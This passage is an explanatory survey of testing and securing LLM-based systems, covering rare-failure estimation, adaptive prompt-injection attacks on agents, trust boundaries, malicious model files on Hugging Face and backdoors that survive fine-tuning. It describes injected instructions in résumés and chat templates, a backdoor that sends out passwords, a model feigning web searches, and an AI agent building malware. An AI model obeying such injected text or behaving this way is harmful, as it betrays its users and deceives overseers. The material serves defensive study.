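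Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage in 2020 by adding a reward for it to existing methods of generating adversarial examples. As coverage rose, the tests found fewer defects, the inputs looked less natural and the network's errors fell more heavily on particular classes, which suggests that coverage is a poor guide to test quality. Other researchers have proposed finer measures based on ranges of activity or patterns across neurons, but none has become an accepted equivalent of code coverage.

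Test teams can measure how much of a list of requirements, attack types or plugin combinations they have covered. OpenAI's test of its Model Spec, for example, reports how many of the spec's clauses it covers. Such counts help with planning, but they can't reveal a blind spot.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use real ChatGPT conversations instead of writing such a list in advance. They remove everything after one of the user's messages and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Coverage depends mostly on how many conversations they sample and how reliably their automated checks spot a bad reply. The method covers what ordinary users do, including things no tester would have thought of, but misses anything an attacker might do that no user in the sample has done.

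### Estimating failures too rare to see

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a very large number of people use a model. Several teams have tried to estimate how likely such failures are without running billions of tests.

Williams and colleagues use the replayed conversations to predict how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur after release. Where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, their method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them. The predicted rates were less dependable. For GPT-5.4, the largest error concerned "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it has searched for information. The team predicted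 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service. They also acknowledge that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million (the chance is about 10 per cent).

A request that a model refuses in every test may still have, say, a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the request's elicitation probability. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they extrapolate from such near-failures by studying how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of requests. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one request in *n* exceeds, they find that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to follow a power law, so it shrinks by about the same proportion with every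 tenfold increase in *n*.

For example, suppose *Q*(100) is 10⁻⁴ and *Q*(1,000) is 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, *Q*(10,000) will be 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6 per cent, and *Q*(100,000) will be 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 2 per cent. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest requests in a test of 100 to 1,000. In their misuse experiments, the predicted worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 requests was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. That's impressive for so little data, but a tenfold error could easily decide whether a company releases a product.

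Another approach makes the failure more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal states to create an unsafe version, *q*, of the original model, *p*. They draw *k* answers from the unsafe version and calculate

estimated risk = (1/*k*) × sum of [*p*(answer) / *q*(answer)] over the harmful answers.

If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer a thousand times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as only a thousandth in the estimate. The method needs white-box access, and with 500 samples it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The study also found that innocent rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another.

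The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only a model's replies and a score for their severity. It starts with random prompts, keeps a fixed share with the worst replies, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, the final group represents about 0.1³, or one in a thousand, of the original prompts. Attackers use essentially the same loop, but this method also tracks how rare each result is. Eshra and colleagues used it to find very long and repetitive replies, which waste computing power, in ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries. They warn against reading the results as rates in real use because the prompts come from an artificial distribution. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier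 and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to partly written replies, giving more of the sampling budget to those that seem likely to end in the failure.

These methods estimate the probability of a failure for a stated set of prompts, and someone has to define the failure in advance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) observes that jailbreaks can make rare failures much more common. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt, and leave changes in the kind of request to later work. The company could use such a forecast to decide how many staff it needs to handle mistakes with ordinary customers, but not to estimate how long a determined attacker would take to cause a failure.

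### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

Many teams test security with a published collection of attacks that worked on earlier systems. This takes little effort and makes products easy to compare, but it can make a system look far safer than it is.

CAISI showed this in January 2025 with an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent does ordinary jobs in four simulated settings: office work, travel booking, workplace chat and banking. Some of the material the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries them out. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks and holding back others for the final test. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time on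 the held-back tasks, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

The model did not change, so the rise from 11 to 81 per cent came from better attacks. Neither figure describes today's models, but the result shows that a low score can mean little when the attacks were written for something else.

The same problem had already appeared in image classification. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Some of the defences stopped standard attacks from computing a useful gradient but left the underlying weaknesses in place. The three researchers got around seven of the nine by adapting their attacks to each defence.

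Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They chose and adapted an attack for each defence, then checked the successes by hand. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Two of the defences add text to the prompt, one to mark which passages to trust and the other to repeat the user's request after the outside material. Attacks on these two succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time in a test with fixed attacks, but over 95 per cent of the time after adaptation.

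Four other defences use a separate detector to block suspicious text. The search succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different task and looks for actions that appear in both runs. The search succeeded against MELON 76 per cent of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95 per cent with that information.

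Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers some advantages by setting no tight limit on computing power and letting the search against the detectors use each detector's confidence, which a real product might not reveal. The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are still worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks. Their main conclusion, that low scores on fixed tests had been misleading, does not depend on these details.

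In a later competition on newer systems, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. With an average of about 19,000 attempts per model, a single success is weak evidence of how vulnerable a model is. The differences between models are more informative. Attacks succeeded much more often against some than others, and the more capable models were not consistently safer.

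The company can still rerun fixed tests, such as last year's attacks, after every change to its assistant to check whether an old failure has returned. To learn how the assistant would fare against a new attacker, the company has to pay people to attack it, tell them about its defences, and record how much time and how many attempts they had.

### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics and choose the cheapest one that works. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a machine-learning model to detect phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the model was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything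 in its training data, and the others that the team examined closely used tricks known for decades.

In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A gradient method that needs 256,000 queries seems inefficient by comparison.

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from tests in which the company's staff attacked products with permission. They often got further with simple hand-written prompts than with sophisticated methods, and they also found ordinary flaws unrelated to the model's opacity. In one video-processing product, an outdated software component let an attacker make the server send requests to internal systems. For systems that detect network intrusions, *A No-Defense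 Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers cannot see the system's gradients or query it freely. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade such a system.

This evidence has gaps. People can report only the incidents they notice, and an attack that evades a detector may leave no sign. The 9,000 phishing pages were ones the detector classified with low confidence, so the sample excludes any page it classified as harmless with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they "cannot prove" that real attackers don't compute gradients.

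The evidence also weakens the fourth premise less than it first seems to. Someone who tries familiar tricks until one works is searching without an explanation, even if he never computes a gradient. The winners of the phishing contest knew a lot about phishing, but they could learn how the detector would react only from its responses. The evidence does undermine the assumption that a company should worry about exotic failures first, because few attackers will spend weeks on the model if the assistant's website still accepts database commands in the username box.

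### When AI systems run the search

Apruzzese and colleagues' argument is about cost, and AI systems reduce the cost of an attacker's labour. Nasr and colleagues' automated search already used language models to suggest changes, but in 2025 people were still better at finding successful attacks. On a subset of the defences, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded every time. This comparison favours the humans because it sets one program against the combined results of a large group. Models have also improved since then, so the gap may well have narrowed or closed.

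Even if AI systems do all the work at lower cost, attackers may continue to rely mostly on ordinary software flaws rather than the model's own failures, because AI systems can search for ordinary flaws too. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited previously unknown errors in conventional software. But a company can no longer assume that nobody will have the patience to try thousands of messages on its assistant.

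Defenders can make repeated attempts harder. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a spam filter at Facebook whose outer layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, before most of them reach the more complex models. The filter combines results from several layers and does not give its verdict immediately, so attackers don't get quick feedback. The password assistant could similarly limit reset attempts on each account, regardless of how many addresses they come from, and give the same brief reply to every failed request.

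These limits do little if the attacker can search for working attacks elsewhere. In the hijacking competition, some attacks worked across many models and situations, and those that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. If the company built its assistant from a public pre-trained model, an attacker can download the same model, test as many messages as he likes on his own computer, and send the company only the few that worked best.

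## How the trust boundary moves when a system contains a learned model

The company built the password assistant on a public model that somebody else made, so attackers may be able to practise on that model. The argument's fifth premise is that outsiders make such parts and can change them, so a trust boundary drawn around the company's own servers leaves out people who can affect what the assistant does. Writers on the subject often say that the boundary "shifts", and they use the word in three senses.

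### Three senses of a shifting boundary

The trust boundary extends back to the training data, because whoever shaped that data also shaped the model's behaviour. Marshall and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on oil-futures data from a well-known, trusted website. An attacker breaks into the website and alters the data, and the company trains on it without noticing. The attacker never accesses the company's own computers. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (2025) points out that an attacker can tamper with training data years before exploiting the model.

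The trust boundary also runs through the model's input. A well-written login form sends the username to the database separately from the command, so nothing a visitor types can run as a command. A language model receives its operator's instructions and outsiders' text in one prompt, and may follow either. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* gives the example of job applicants who hide a line of white text on a résumé's white background, telling any AI that reads it to describe them as an excellent fit. The employer asked only for a summary, but the model may also follow the applicant's instruction.

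Finally, the boundary changes after the test. Suppose the company tests the assistant when it can send reset links only to the email address on file, and a month later lets it update that address too. The model's weights are the same, but a persuasive message that could once have caused an unwanted email can now let an attacker take over an account. A new model version can have a similar effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* advises operators to "treat any change as a new security-relevant release", which is sensible but means a lot of testing for a company that changes something every week.

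A system can have one of these problems without the others. For example, a company that trains a model from scratch on its own records faces little risk from outside datasets, but if the model reads customers' messages, untrusted text still enters its prompt.

### Microsoft's statements of 2019 and 2026

In 2019, Marshall and colleagues advised Microsoft's reviewers to assume that both the training data and its provider had been compromised. They called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect or counter it and developers depended on unvetted public datasets.

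Those reasons justify caution, but they don't show that poisoning was a greater threat than any other. Marshall and colleagues count no incidents, and the oil-futures attack is hypothetical. However, the advice to assume compromise is a planning rule that doesn't depend on how often poisoning happens. Reviewers who follow it ask whether the data provider could tell its customers about a break-in, whether the team could trace a bad record to when it entered the dataset, and whether it could go back to an earlier model and retrain. The answers would be useful even if nobody ever attacked, because accidental errors enter a dataset the same way. The rule's weakness is that it doesn't tell a team when to stop checking, or how to choose between datasets when all of them are suspect.

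In February 2026, Microsoft wrote that AI "dissolves the discrete trust zones assumed by traditional SDL", the company's Secure Development Lifecycle. A trust zone is the area inside a trust boundary. Microsoft said that losing these zones makes it hard to enforce sensitivity labels and limits on what data may be used for. It also said, without giving figures, that model updates and new tools arrive faster than reviewers can examine them.

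Most of this is assertion. In the one worked example, an attacker poisons a login system's model so that it accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle as proof of identity. The example illustrates tampering with training data, which could happen even if the system's other trust zones were all intact.

Another post, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, gives more of an argument. Traditional software treats untrusted input as data, whereas an AI system takes in conversation and instructions as a single stream, any part of which may act as an instruction. This is a good reason to think that trust zones merge inside the model. Microsoft still sees boundaries in these systems, however. The post calls the process that assembles the prompt "a first-class security boundary", and Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* tells teams to document their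 trust boundaries even though the paths of data and control blur.

*Applying security fundamentals to AI*, from March 2026, goes further and describes AI as software with the same basic security concerns as any other. Microsoft lists its deputy security chief, Yonatan Zunger, as the author of both this post and the February one. The two posts are compatible if "dissolves" refers only to what happens inside the model. Ordinary code can still enforce boundaries for the servers, databases and accounts around it.

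### Why data labels don't survive a model

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* makes a more careful case than Microsoft's posts. In it, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), a group from Google, Meta and several universities, tried to apply established security principles to AI agents and recorded where they ran into trouble. One such principle is information-flow control, in which software attaches labels such as "confidential" or "untrusted" to data and carries them along as a program uses the data. If a program computes *c* = *a* + *b*, then *c* gets the labels of both *a* and *b*:

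*L*(*c*) = *L*(*a*) ∪ *L*(*b*).

Any value that played no part in the sum keeps the labels it had. With a language model, nobody can reliably tell which parts of the prompt influenced which words of the reply. The only safe rule is to give the reply every label found anywhere in the prompt:

*L*(reply) = *L*(*x*₁) ∪ *L*(*x*₂) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*ₙ).

If the assistant's prompt contains the company's instructions, a customer's message and a confidential note from the customer's file, every reply counts as both untrusted and confidential, even "Good morning". A rule against sending confidential material to customers would then block everything the assistant wrote. Security researchers call this problem label explosion, and it partly supports Microsoft's remark about sensitivity labels.

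The company can avoid part of the problem by leaving the confidential note out of the prompt. It would then enforce the boundary in ordinary code, before the model runs.

### A trusted computing base that sometimes fails

When the assistant decides who gets a reset link, its weights become part of the trusted computing base, because the guarantee that links go only to account owners now depends on them. Christodorescu and colleagues describe such a base as probabilistic and opaque. They contrast it with the no-execute bit, a hardware feature that marks memory as data so that the processor never runs its contents as a program. Other defences can rely on the bit because this guarantee has no exceptions. If it failed even 1 per cent of the time, an attacker could exploit those failures.

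They add that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a rule, and that attackers can search efficiently for inputs that make it fail. A second imperfect check helps less than one might expect. If two checks each miss 1 per cent of attacks and their errors are independent, one attack in 10,000 still gets past both, and a persistent attacker can keep trying until one does. If both checks use similar models, wording that gets past one may well get past the other.

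The word "probabilistic" is slightly misleading, because chance alone doesn't make a defence weak. The probability of guessing a 128-bit encryption key at the first attempt is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The assistant's probability of failure is much larger, nobody knows it exactly, and the attacker can raise it by choosing his words. Christodorescu and colleagues come close to this point when they write in their conclusion that provable defences rest on a stated assumption, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and that it is unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI agent. They also define a trusted computing base as something the attacker cannot influence. A model that processes the attacker's messages doesn't meet that definition, even if it always gives the same reply to the same message.

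Whether the model belongs in the trusted computing base depends on the guarantee. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to attack AI agents, includes the model's weights in the base, yet calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking. These positions are compatible because the company has to protect the weights from tampering whether or not it relies on what the model writes. If ordinary software checks a code sent to the customer's phone before it releases a link, nothing the assistant writes can break that guarantee. Microsoft's March post turns this into a general rule that AI should never make access-control decisions.

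The rule covers only decisions that ordinary software can make. The assistant in the security operations centre described earlier summarises incidents, and no conventional program can check whether a summary omits an important sign of intrusion. Christodorescu and colleagues think it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to build provable defences on a base that includes a language model.

### Permissions that depend on the request

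An Android app usually does a fixed set of jobs. Its developer chooses permissions from a list, the user can see them, and a reviewer can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent that can do almost anything in a browser has no fixed set of jobs.

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with GitLab, a website where programmers store code and discuss problems, called issues. A user asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 saying the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but should have no access to anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session.

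The user then asks for a summary of issue 745. The agent still needs to read the issue, but it no longer needs the permission to comment that the first request required. That permission is now a risk, because the discussion may include text from strangers and the agent might follow instructions in that text about what to post. The system could safely clear the agent's working context and reset its permissions for each request, but the agent would then lose everything it has learned. If the system keeps the context, the strangers' text is still there when the system decides what the agent may do next.

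The right permissions can change during a request. If issue 745 depends on another issue, the agent may decide to read and summarise both, and the user would probably be pleased. But the agent has expanded its task because of text it found while working, which also happens in a prompt injection. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the two by the source of the text and the size of the change. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) proposes a boundary that expands as an agent works, because a fixed one can block information that the task requires.

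When an agent's permissions are chosen for each request, a tester has to test the procedure that chooses them, because there is no single list to approve. This means deciding how much access is enough for each sample request.

This applies mainly to general-purpose agents. The password assistant has one job, so the company can fix its permissions in advance. In its March post, Microsoft recommends this approach, which it calls "least agency", and observes that most AI systems are meant for limited purposes.

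### The line between decision and action

Permissions also need a place where software can enforce them. When an ordinary program wants to open a file, it must ask the operating system, which can apply a rule about that file. Many browser agents instead act through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks can't distinguish posting a comment from deleting an issue, and it may stop working when someone redesigns the page. Software may have no way to apply a rule as general as "do only what the user wants". Christodorescu and colleagues describe the line between decision and action as blurry for this reason.

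This problem seems easier to solve than the other two. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser has to send the website a request, and that request usually identifies the operation. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that applies its rules to these requests. The boundary still exists, but engineers have to find a level where rules make sense.

### Thompson's compiler

Even in ordinary software, trusting a program already meant trusting more than its source code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the Unix developer Ken Thompson (1984) described how to use a compiler to hide a secret password in a login program without leaving a trace in the login program's source code. A compiler is the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run.

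1. He altered the compiler to recognise the Unix login program and add a password that would let him log in as any user.
2. He altered it again to recognise its own source code, so that it would insert both alterations whenever it translated a new copy of itself.
3. He translated the altered compiler once, installed the result and removed both alterations from the source code.

Anyone who later compiled the clean source code would get another corrupted compiler, which would produce a corrupted login program. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He spoke of "training" the compiler when explaining how it could retain something its source code no longer spelled out.

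This closely resembles a poisoned model. In both cases, someone the company may never have dealt with determined the program's behaviour at an earlier stage, and the company cannot find the tampering by reading the code it has.

But Thompson's attack has a remedy, which Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proved correct under stated assumptions. In the simplest case, a tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a different compiler that she trusts, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is uncorrupted, the second result should match it bit for bit. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted one. After a match, the tester can go back to reading the source code, because she knows the compiler corresponds to it.

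For a learned model, the closest equivalent to source code is the training program, the data and the random numbers used in training. A company could in principle repeat the training and compare the weights, but few could afford to do this for a large model. Even if nobody had tampered with the original weights, the two sets may not match exactly, because computers that divide up the arithmetic differently can round the results differently. An exact match would also be less informative than it is for a compiler. It would show that the weights came from that data, but experiments on subliminal learning suggest that reading the data might not reveal what the model had learned.

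A corrupted agent's output can feed back into its later input, which Schneier on Security describes as Thompson's attack "all over again". Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested a similar idea on three coding agents that rewrite parts of themselves after attempting practice tasks. When the researchers tampered with the tasks, later versions of an agent in some cases wrote insecure code on unrelated work, and the fault often persisted after further rounds with clean tasks.

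However, the attack was much less dependable than Thompson's. Its success varied with the underlying model and with how the agent improved itself, neither of which an attacker would control. On one of the three agents, it worked only after the researchers changed an internal instruction. Inherited traits can also fade, whereas Thompson's compiler copies its alterations exactly every time. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes the slow decay of a preference for owls over ten generations of models, each trained on number sequences from the one before.

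### Software packages and browser scripts

Most applications include packages that strangers write and update. A company can record a package's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and refuse any other version. This check works equally well for a model's downloaded weights. It prevents unannounced changes but doesn't show that the approved version is safe. It also doesn't help a company that rents a model over the internet, because the company never has the file.

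Browser scripts are a closer precedent, since a web page can load third-party code while someone is using it. Christodorescu and colleagues find that agents lack most of what makes these scripts manageable.

| Question | Script on a web page | Text that an agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Where did it come from? | The page usually names an address | The source is hard to establish |
| Has it changed since approval? | The browser can compare fingerprints | Often nobody approved a version |
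| What can it reach? | The browser limits the data it can read and can isolate it | Limits are missing, or depend on the model obeying them |
| Who chose to include it? | The website's owner | Often the agent, during the task |

They also examined 11 attacks on real agent products and report that all 11 violated secure information flow, the long-established principle that data should move only where a policy allows. They compare several to code injection, in which an attacker's input runs as part of a program. They conclude that traditional methods can stop many attacks on agents but that some raise new problems.

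*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications with a catalogue of software weaknesses, and finds counterparts for all except misinformation. Most of the risks therefore look familiar, although one of the entries matched to prompt injection was written for language models. Even where a risk has a counterpart, the old remedy may not work. Programmers can prevent most database injection by sending the command and the data separately, but nobody has found an equally dependable way to separate the two inside a prompt.

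### Whether existing threat modelling is enough

In *PHANTOM-B*, the threat-modelling specialist Shostack (2026) sees less need for new methods. He argues that the four-question framework he already teaches still works for language models. The questions are what a team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it and whether it did a good job. He also argues that data-flow diagrams need no extension to cover language models or the servers that connect them to tools. In his example, weights downloaded from Hugging Face enter a product much as any other outside component would.

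The diagram seems adequate for much of the fifth premise. A team can draw the provider of the weights, the sources of retrieved text and every plugin as boxes, with trust boundaries across the arrows between them. The team cannot draw a boundary inside the prompt, but it can treat the model's output as no more trustworthy than the least trusted text in the prompt.

Shostack concedes more about what can go wrong. He accepts that STRIDE, a checklist security teams have long used for threats such as tampering and information disclosure, may miss threats specific to language models. PHANTOM-B supplements it with eight prompts, including prompt injection, training problems and over-reliance on the model. He considers prompt injection currently unsolvable, and describes the best available defences as "probabilistic, rather than reliable". So he largely agrees with Christodorescu and colleagues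 about the technical difficulty. He claims that teams can find and organise the threats with familiar methods, but this doesn't mean that familiar tests or defences will deal with them.

Shostack's company sells threat modelling training, so he has a commercial interest in the method's survival. Dandy defends the four questions in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, on the company's own blog, but also writes that teams can't model a language model as they would a traditional database, because the boundaries are fuzzier.

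Existing methods also help only if people apply them. Shostack recalls a student in a recent course who had a language model draw a system diagram and judged it "pretty good". The class had discussed the importance of trust boundaries, but the diagram had none.

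## Pre-trained weights and public datasets

The company with the password assistant downloaded the model's weights from a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face, and the people who made those weights had trained them on text that strangers wrote. Someone along that chain could have prepared a file that runs malicious code on any computer that opens it, posed as a well-known publisher, or trained the model to misbehave in response to a chosen trigger. The company needs a separate test for each of these attacks.

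| What the company wants to know | How it can check | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can opening the file run hostile code? | Choose a format that holds only numbers, read any code that comes with it, and open it first on an isolated machine | Who made the file, and how the model behaves |
| Is it the file its publisher released? | Compare its checksum or signature with the publisher's | Whether the publisher is honest and careful |
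| Does the model contain unwanted behaviour? | Test what the model writes and does, and scan it for backdoors | Triggers and failures that nobody tried |

A valid signature identifies who signed a download, but it does not show that the contents are safe. The signer may be an attacker who put hostile code in the file, or an honest publisher who did not know that somebody had poisoned the model's training data.

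### Files that run code when they load

Many older models come as pickle files, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and an attacker can add instructions that run any command, so loading the file can be enough to infect a computer. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes models on Hugging Face with hidden code that ran system commands as soon as someone loaded them. Scanners catch only some of these files. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found at least two malicious models that had evaded detection.

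The newer safetensors format leaves the instructions out. A safetensors file lists the model's tensors, which are tables of numbers, and then gives the numbers. An attacker also cannot append a program to the end, because the software that loads the file rejects it unless the listed tensors fill it exactly (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*).

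But people usually download a model as a folder, and a safe weight file does not make the rest of the folder safe. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake language model on Hugging Face that stole passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that the model's configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python files. Anyone who loaded the model with the option to trust its code would run those files before the software read any weights. An AI agent had built the fake, and 14 seconds after the upload the hostile code ran on the agent's machine and leaked the agent's keys. Five hours later the same account posted a model that contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

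People who run language models on their own computers often use a third format, GGUF. It stores the weights together with a chat template, a small program that combines the user's message with any standing instructions into the text that the model reads. The usual software runs the template in an engine that cannot reach the operating system, but an attacker can still use the template to add text that the user never sees. Safetensors models come with the same kind of template in a separate file, so switching to that format does not remove the risk.

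On 26 November 2026 Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Three had templates containing an instruction, triggered when the user's message included a common phrase, for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The other two had a program for controlling Windows computers hidden after the last tensor, where the software never reads. Their publisher then rewrote the templates so that the models would begin every reply with a command that unpacked the program, presumably hoping some users would copy and run the command.

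The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Düzgün's headline calls these victims, but Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and not every download leads to an infection. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of them to the two models with the hidden program. Copies from before 26 November contain the program but not the template that gets a user to start it, so most of those 1,946 downloads were probably dormant copies.

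Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but the count covers only GGUF files, and Hugging Face had already removed other malicious models, so this isn't the share of dangerous models on the site. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) puts the number of malicious entries in the hundreds, but that total combines Hugging Face with ClawHub, a site for AI agent add-ons. Nobody seems to have a reliable overall rate.

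### Impostors, changed files and valid signatures

The simplest way to check a downloaded file is to compare its cryptographic hash, or checksum, with the one the publisher announced. The company should get the announced hash from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the hash beside it. A digital signature avoids this problem, but only if the company knows whose key to expect.

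Many people choose a model by its name, and attackers exploit this. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text. Somebody soon uploaded a fake under the account name Open-OSS, with a nearly identical description and a script that installed data-stealing software on Windows computers. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. Researchers suspect that the attackers inflated these numbers to make the model look trustworthy, so the download count is a poor guide to both the harm done and the model's trustworthiness. Researchers also found six more repositories with a similar script.

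Checking the files against OpenAI's key would have exposed the fake, but checking only for a valid signature would not, because the people behind Open-OSS could have signed the files with their own key.

If a publisher deletes its account and the site lets someone else register the old name, any program that downloads the model by name will fetch the new owner's file. Recording the hash of the approved version, as is done for software packages, prevents this.

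The two GGUF models with the hidden program show the limits of that precaution. A company that had recorded the hash of one of them before 26 November would have noticed when the template changed, but the version it had approved already contained the program.

### Whether fine-tuning removes planted behaviour

Backdoor scanners miss some planted behaviours, and the company might hope that its own fine-tuning would overwrite these. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on three coding models in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor that made a model send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker whenever a certain comment appeared in the code it was working on. Then, as an unsuspecting developer might, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 records of successful, harmless coding work, followed by reinforcement learning,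 in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

In this experiment the attacker is the supplier, so the model's signature would be perfectly valid.

The backdoor worked every time before the developer's training. The table gives the percentage of triggered tests in which it still worked afterwards. The last two columns are for a version that the attacker had trained further before release to make the backdoor last.

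| Size of model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion weights | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion weights | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Each figure comes from 100 tests, so differences of a point or two mean little. Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning had little effect on what remained.

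A short calculation helps explain why some backdoors last. Let *L*_b measure how badly the model performs the planted behaviour, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. One small step of ordinary training changes it to roughly

*L*_b(new) ≈ *L*_b(old) − *η* (*g*_b · *g*_c),

where *η* is the size of the step, *g*_b is the gradient of *L*_b (how it changes as each weight changes) and *g*_c is the gradient for the clean training task. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, *L*_b rises and the backdoor weakens. If they point in unrelated directions, the product is near zero and training barely touches the backdoor. An attacker who knows roughly what the developer will train on can therefore look for a version of the backdoor that the training will not oppose. Zhan and colleagues assume such an attacker, who knows the kind of task but never sees the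 developer's data.

The results for their largest model also give defenders some hope. The clean version solved 33.7 per cent of a standard set of coding tasks, but the version with the ordinary backdoor solved only 6.7 per cent before the developer's training began. A customer who compared that result with the publisher's advertised score would have been suspicious, though a more careful attacker might avoid the drop in performance.

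Other results are mixed. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) finds that simple backdoors fade as a model is updated further, while one designed to last keeps over 99 per cent of its effect. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on pairs of better and worse answers, many of them to harmful requests, switched off a backdoor that made models comply with such requests. This training probably worked because it covered the same kind of request as the backdoor. The harmless coding work in the other experiment did not train the model against leaking passwords.

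This suggests that the company should test the password assistant's model for planted behaviour both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a few thousand support conversations may not remove a backdoor whose trigger no customer has ever written.

### Datasets that change after someone has checked them

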